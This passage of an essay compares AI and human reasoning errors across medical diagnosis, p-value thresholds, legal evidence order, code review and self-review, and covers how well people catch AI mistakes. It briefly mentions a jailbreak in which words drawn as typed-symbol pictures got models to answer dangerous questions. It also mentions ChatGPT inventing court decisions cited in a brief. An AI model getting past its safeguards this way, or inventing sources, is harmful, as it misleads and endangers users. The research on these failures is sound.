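| Framing | Survival or mortality statistics | Recommended lung cancer surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Primacy | Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | Listed a blood clot in the lung as a possibility | 100% | 26% |
| Hindsight | Patient later died or recovered | Called the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
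| Base-rate neglect | Disease common or rare | Corrected for false positives | 94% | 93% |

The framing gap was 63 percentage points for GPT-4 and 34 points for physicians in earlier research. Gemini showed no framing effect in the same case, and some of its other biases were in the opposite direction from people's.

The imaginary clinicians' characteristics made little difference, so the 500 answers are closer to 500 attempts by one model than to the opinions of 500 doctors. The human figures also come from separate studies, and both models are now old.

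GPT-4 did better on exam questions. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024) reworded 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam to trigger common biases, and GPT-4 stood out among the six models tested for resisting them. Biases may be easier to resist on an exam question because it has a right answer, whereas a recommendation about surgery depends partly on how someone weighs the risks.

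### One misleading detail

In June 2026, Nadkarni and Omar's *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* tested 22 models and 47 clinicians, some of them medical students, on the same cases. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The most probable of the four diagnoses offered is an ordinary respiratory infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which brings malaria to mind.

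Both versions offered the same options, and the researchers varied their order. The table gives results for the 21 cases that both clinicians and models answered. The three strongest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Clinicians | All models | Three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the added detail | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| Wrong with the added detail | 45% | 88% | 61% |
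| Chose the diagnosis that the detail suggests | 28% | 85% | 59% |
| Chose another wrong diagnosis | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| Suggested diagnosis as a share of wrong answers | 61% | 97% | 97% |

Without the detail, the strongest models made far fewer errors than the clinicians. With it, they made more errors, and nearly all of these were the mistake clinicians made most often. The models made this mistake about twice as often as people did.

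However, the effect is probably smaller than it appears in the 21 cases. The models also answered 79 cases that the clinicians didn't see. Across all 100, the detail raised the strongest models' choice of the suggested diagnosis from 23% to 51%. That is a rise of 28 percentage points, compared with 59 points on the 21 cases. It is unknown how clinicians would have done on the other 79.

Some of these answers may also not be mistakes. A doctor would normally want to rule out malaria in a feverish patient just back from Nigeria, although the question asks only for the most probable diagnosis. The researchers say they revised or removed cases in which the detail could make the suggested diagnosis correct. But with the detail included, only 55% of the clinicians' answers matched the answer key.

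The researchers switched reasoning off in all the models, and the clinicians' median time on these cases was about ten seconds, so the results may not apply to reasoning models or to doctors with real patients.

More capable models didn't consistently make the error less often. Within one generation of OpenAI models, the error rate rose with size, from 82.5% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 85.3% for Mini and 92.5% for the full model. It then fell to 53.6% for GPT-5.5.

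Instructing the strongest models to prioritise how common each disease is reduced the share of the 100 cases in which they chose the suggested diagnosis from 51% to 26%. Instructing them instead to avoid missing rare and serious diseases raised it to 74%. GPT-4 had avoided base-rate neglect in the earlier study, but that question required a calculation. Here the models had to recognise for themselves that disease frequency mattered.

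### The 0.05 threshold

Scientists commonly report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Many researchers treat significant results as proof of an effect and all other results as proof of no effect, although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence.

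In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave twelve models three questions on which academic researchers had already made this mistake. In one, 52% of patients recover on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model is asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on drug A. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when p is 0.051. The best answer is therefore "yes" in both cases.

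Each model answered 100 times for each p-value. At 0.049, eleven of the twelve said yes every time, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did so 75 times. The results at 0.051 were very different:

| Developer | Number of times out of 100 that each model said yes at p = 0.051 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 4, GPT-4 1, GPT-4 Turbo 0, GPT-4o Mini 99, GPT-4o 31 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro 23, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0 |
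| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 100, Claude 3 Sonnet 93, Claude 3 Opus 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0 |

Among the Anthropic models, the two most capable made the human error every time, and the smallest, Haiku, never did. But Haiku may have done well by ignoring the p-value. When McShane and colleagues added the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, which warn against relying on a threshold, Haiku's score at a p-value of 0.051 fell from 100 to 0. GPT-4o Mini also had a threshold, but a higher one, answering yes 99 times at 0.051 and never at 0.101.

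Nearly all the wrong answers were "cannot be determined". That would be defensible as caution if the answer at 0.049 had not been yes.

Another question asked which group of patients in a study had lived longer, when the averages were 8.2 and 7.5 months. Statistical significance does not affect which average is larger, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 100 correct answers when the p-value was 0.049 and none when it was 0.051. When each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", the model was right every time. That wording had made little difference to human researchers, so the model made the same error as they did, but under somewhat different conditions.

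Stranger errors disappeared in newer models. In 258 of 6,000 trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that the group that lived longer had lived less long, and McShane and colleagues report no such answers from the later OpenAI models. Reasoning didn't remove the human error, at least in early 2025, when the reasoning model o3-mini still switched its answer at 0.05 on two of the three questions. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates that newer models may do worse because they imitate people more effectively. The experiment can't test that explanation, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

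### The order of evidence in criminal cases

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. In the original experiment, 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers gave English translations to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and ran 720 trials with each model.

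People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The facts were the same in either order, so a consistent judge would give the same rating both times. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or in people.

Some participants also had to give a rating halfway through. In people, this strengthened the influence of whatever evidence came last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final guilt rating in both orders, which did not happen with people. GPT-5.2 was somewhat closer to the human pattern, because the extra rating raised its final rating only when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-5.2 had weaker biases than GPT-4o, but the bias that remained looked more like people's.

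Instructions to behave like a careful legal expert didn't remove the effect of order. Telling the models to be ready to justify their ratings didn't reliably change the effect in GPT-4o, and increased it in GPT-5.2 by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale. The researchers asked for only a number, so these results don't show what either model would do if it first analysed the evidence in writing.

### Errors that someone caught

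Controlled cases show that a model can make a mistake, but not how often the mistake does harm. Records from real work might show how often it does, if they included mistakes that nobody noticed.

Court filings are the best-known example. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. This error fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. Case names and numbers follow a familiar format, but the format doesn't indicate whether a case exists. Lawyers rarely make up whole decisions when they work without AI, though they do misread real ones.

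Court records can show that a type of AI error occurs in practice and gets past professionals. They can't show how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations lawyers removed beforehand. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, whereas a subtle misreading of a real case may pass as a matter of opinion. The records could therefore make AI errors look less like human errors than they are.

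Software leaves a fuller record, because developers keep a history of every change. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that the amount of merged work, meaning changes accepted into the shared code, doubled while revert rates stayed flat. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because it caused a problem. The result is evidence against a large drop in the quality of the accepted work. It doesn't measure how often the AI was wrong, as an invented example shows:

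| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 250 |
| Faulty changes proposed | 10 | 50 |
| Faulty changes that reviewers reject | 8 | 46 |
| Changes merged | 92 | 204 |
| Faulty changes merged | 2 | 4 |
| Faulty share of merged changes | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The share of proposals with a fault doubled from 10% to 20%, but the merged code looks as good as before because reviewers rejected more proposals. Reviewers also had five times as many faults to find. Even if the share of merged changes with a fault stayed the same, twice as many faulty changes got through. Revert counts also leave out other problems, such as faults that a developer fixes with a new change or that nobody has found yet.

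An audit avoids some of these problems by checking every answer in a sample. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Fletcher and Verckist in which 45% of AI answers contained at least one significant problem, often with the sources. Unlike the court records, that figure has a known denominator. It still depends on what the auditors count as significant, and without a similar audit of human work it can't show whether AI or people make more errors.

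### When the reviewer is the same model

Developers increasingly have a model review its own work before a person sees it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, 2026) measured whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, apply an idea the same way when writing an answer and when judging it. For example, they asked models to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the new question. Some models made the change successfully but then picked a different option.

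To test whether more consistent models are safer, the researchers measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that AI systems had made and physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimated that a 0.1 rise in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

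One of the twelve consistency tests accounted for much of this relationship. It checks whether a model will write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then accept it. Models fail similarly in the medical collection, giving broadly sound advice about how urgently a patient needs care but leaving out the warning signs that should send the patient to hospital. A model that leaves something out when writing an answer may well miss the omission when checking it.

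The relationship holds across models, but within a single model, greater consistency about a medical concept doesn't help predict whether the model will make mistakes about that concept. With only ten models, some other difference between them could produce the pattern. Some may be more inclined to say yes when asked whether an answer is good, which would raise their consistency on many of the tests. The study therefore doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. It still gives a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as evidence that the answer is right, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that repeated errors are the hardest to detect.

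### Safeguards designed for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders argue that society already has good defences against human error, and that AI needs different ones. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff count surgical instruments so that they leave none inside the patient. Human mistakes are predictable, they say, because they occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, cluster together, vary with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They claim that AI mistakes have none of these features.

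Schneier and Sanders's claim about knowledge is the most doubtful. They write that AI errors are spread more evenly across topics than human errors, so that a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. However, GPT-5 reliably solved some of METR's tasks and reliably failed others, and physicians did worse than usual on the cases that models got wrong. AI errors therefore have a pattern that partly overlaps with what people find difficult.

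The pattern of errors is still hard for users to guess. For example, a model may solve a famous puzzle and then fail on a disguised version of it.

Models' mistakes cluster, at least within one piece of work. Chakrabarti found this for unsupported claims in long answers. An obvious mistake is therefore a reason to distrust the rest of the answer, as it would be with a person.

Models don't get tired from one conversation to the next, so the comparison with casino dealers holds literally. Within a conversation, however, mistakes can build up. Starting a new one may reduce them, as changing dealers does in a casino. Models can also be distracted, as in the example of the patient's trip to Nigeria.

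The claim about ignorance has more support. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. But developers can train models to decline to answer, as GPT-5-thinking-mini often did. People aren't always better at knowing when they're wrong, as a trivia quiz in Cash and colleagues' study showed. In Nadkarni and Omar's study, clinicians who chose the misleading diagnosis were somewhat less confident on average than those who chose correctly, but the relationship was unclear once the researchers allowed for differences between cases and between clinicians.

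Schneier and Sanders acknowledge some similarities between human and AI errors. For example, a small change of wording affects both opinion poll results and chatbots' answers. But they also mention an attack that no person would fall for, in which researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing words as pictures made of typed symbols.

Two proposed remedies are training models to make more human-like mistakes and building new ways to catch the strange ones. The first rests on the assumption that human-like mistakes are easier to catch. That is true of slips a colleague would notice, but not of mistakes the colleague shares. A scientist who believes in the 0.05 significance threshold won't object when a model applies it, whereas anyone who looks up an invented court case can easily find that it doesn't exist.

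One new method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in different words and combine the answers. This reduces random errors but not those the model repeats every time. Some older safeguards work whatever the cause of a mistake. Counting surgical instruments reveals a missing one whether a tired nurse or a faulty machine lost it, and double-entry bookkeeping can expose an error by either a clerk or a model. But a second opinion helps only if the second adviser tends to make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones.

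### What people expect and what they notice

Safeguards also depend on people knowing when to use them. *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to its performance on another. It collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent ways that a program can predict.

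The models didn't always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A weak model fails often enough that people stop relying on it. People trust a stronger model after seeing its impressive answers, so they also give it questions it can't handle. A model can therefore be more accurate overall and still cause more harm in use. The models in this study are now old, and users may have since learned where to be careful.

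People who check answers can miss errors too. Oliveira and colleagues had evaluators rate answers from several models in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused separate qualities, such as correctness and relevance. The evaluators rated only models' answers, so the study doesn't show whether AI errors are harder to notice than equally fluent human errors.

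Financial incentives help people catch AI errors, but people still miss many of them. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, examined how readily people adopt an AI system's answers instead of reasoning for themselves. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with help from Claude, reports that financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that participants overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, participants' accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Some gap is unavoidable, because a correct answer helps anyone who would otherwise have failed. But participants who trusted AI more were less likely to override its mistakes, so if greater accuracy increases people's trust, they may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.
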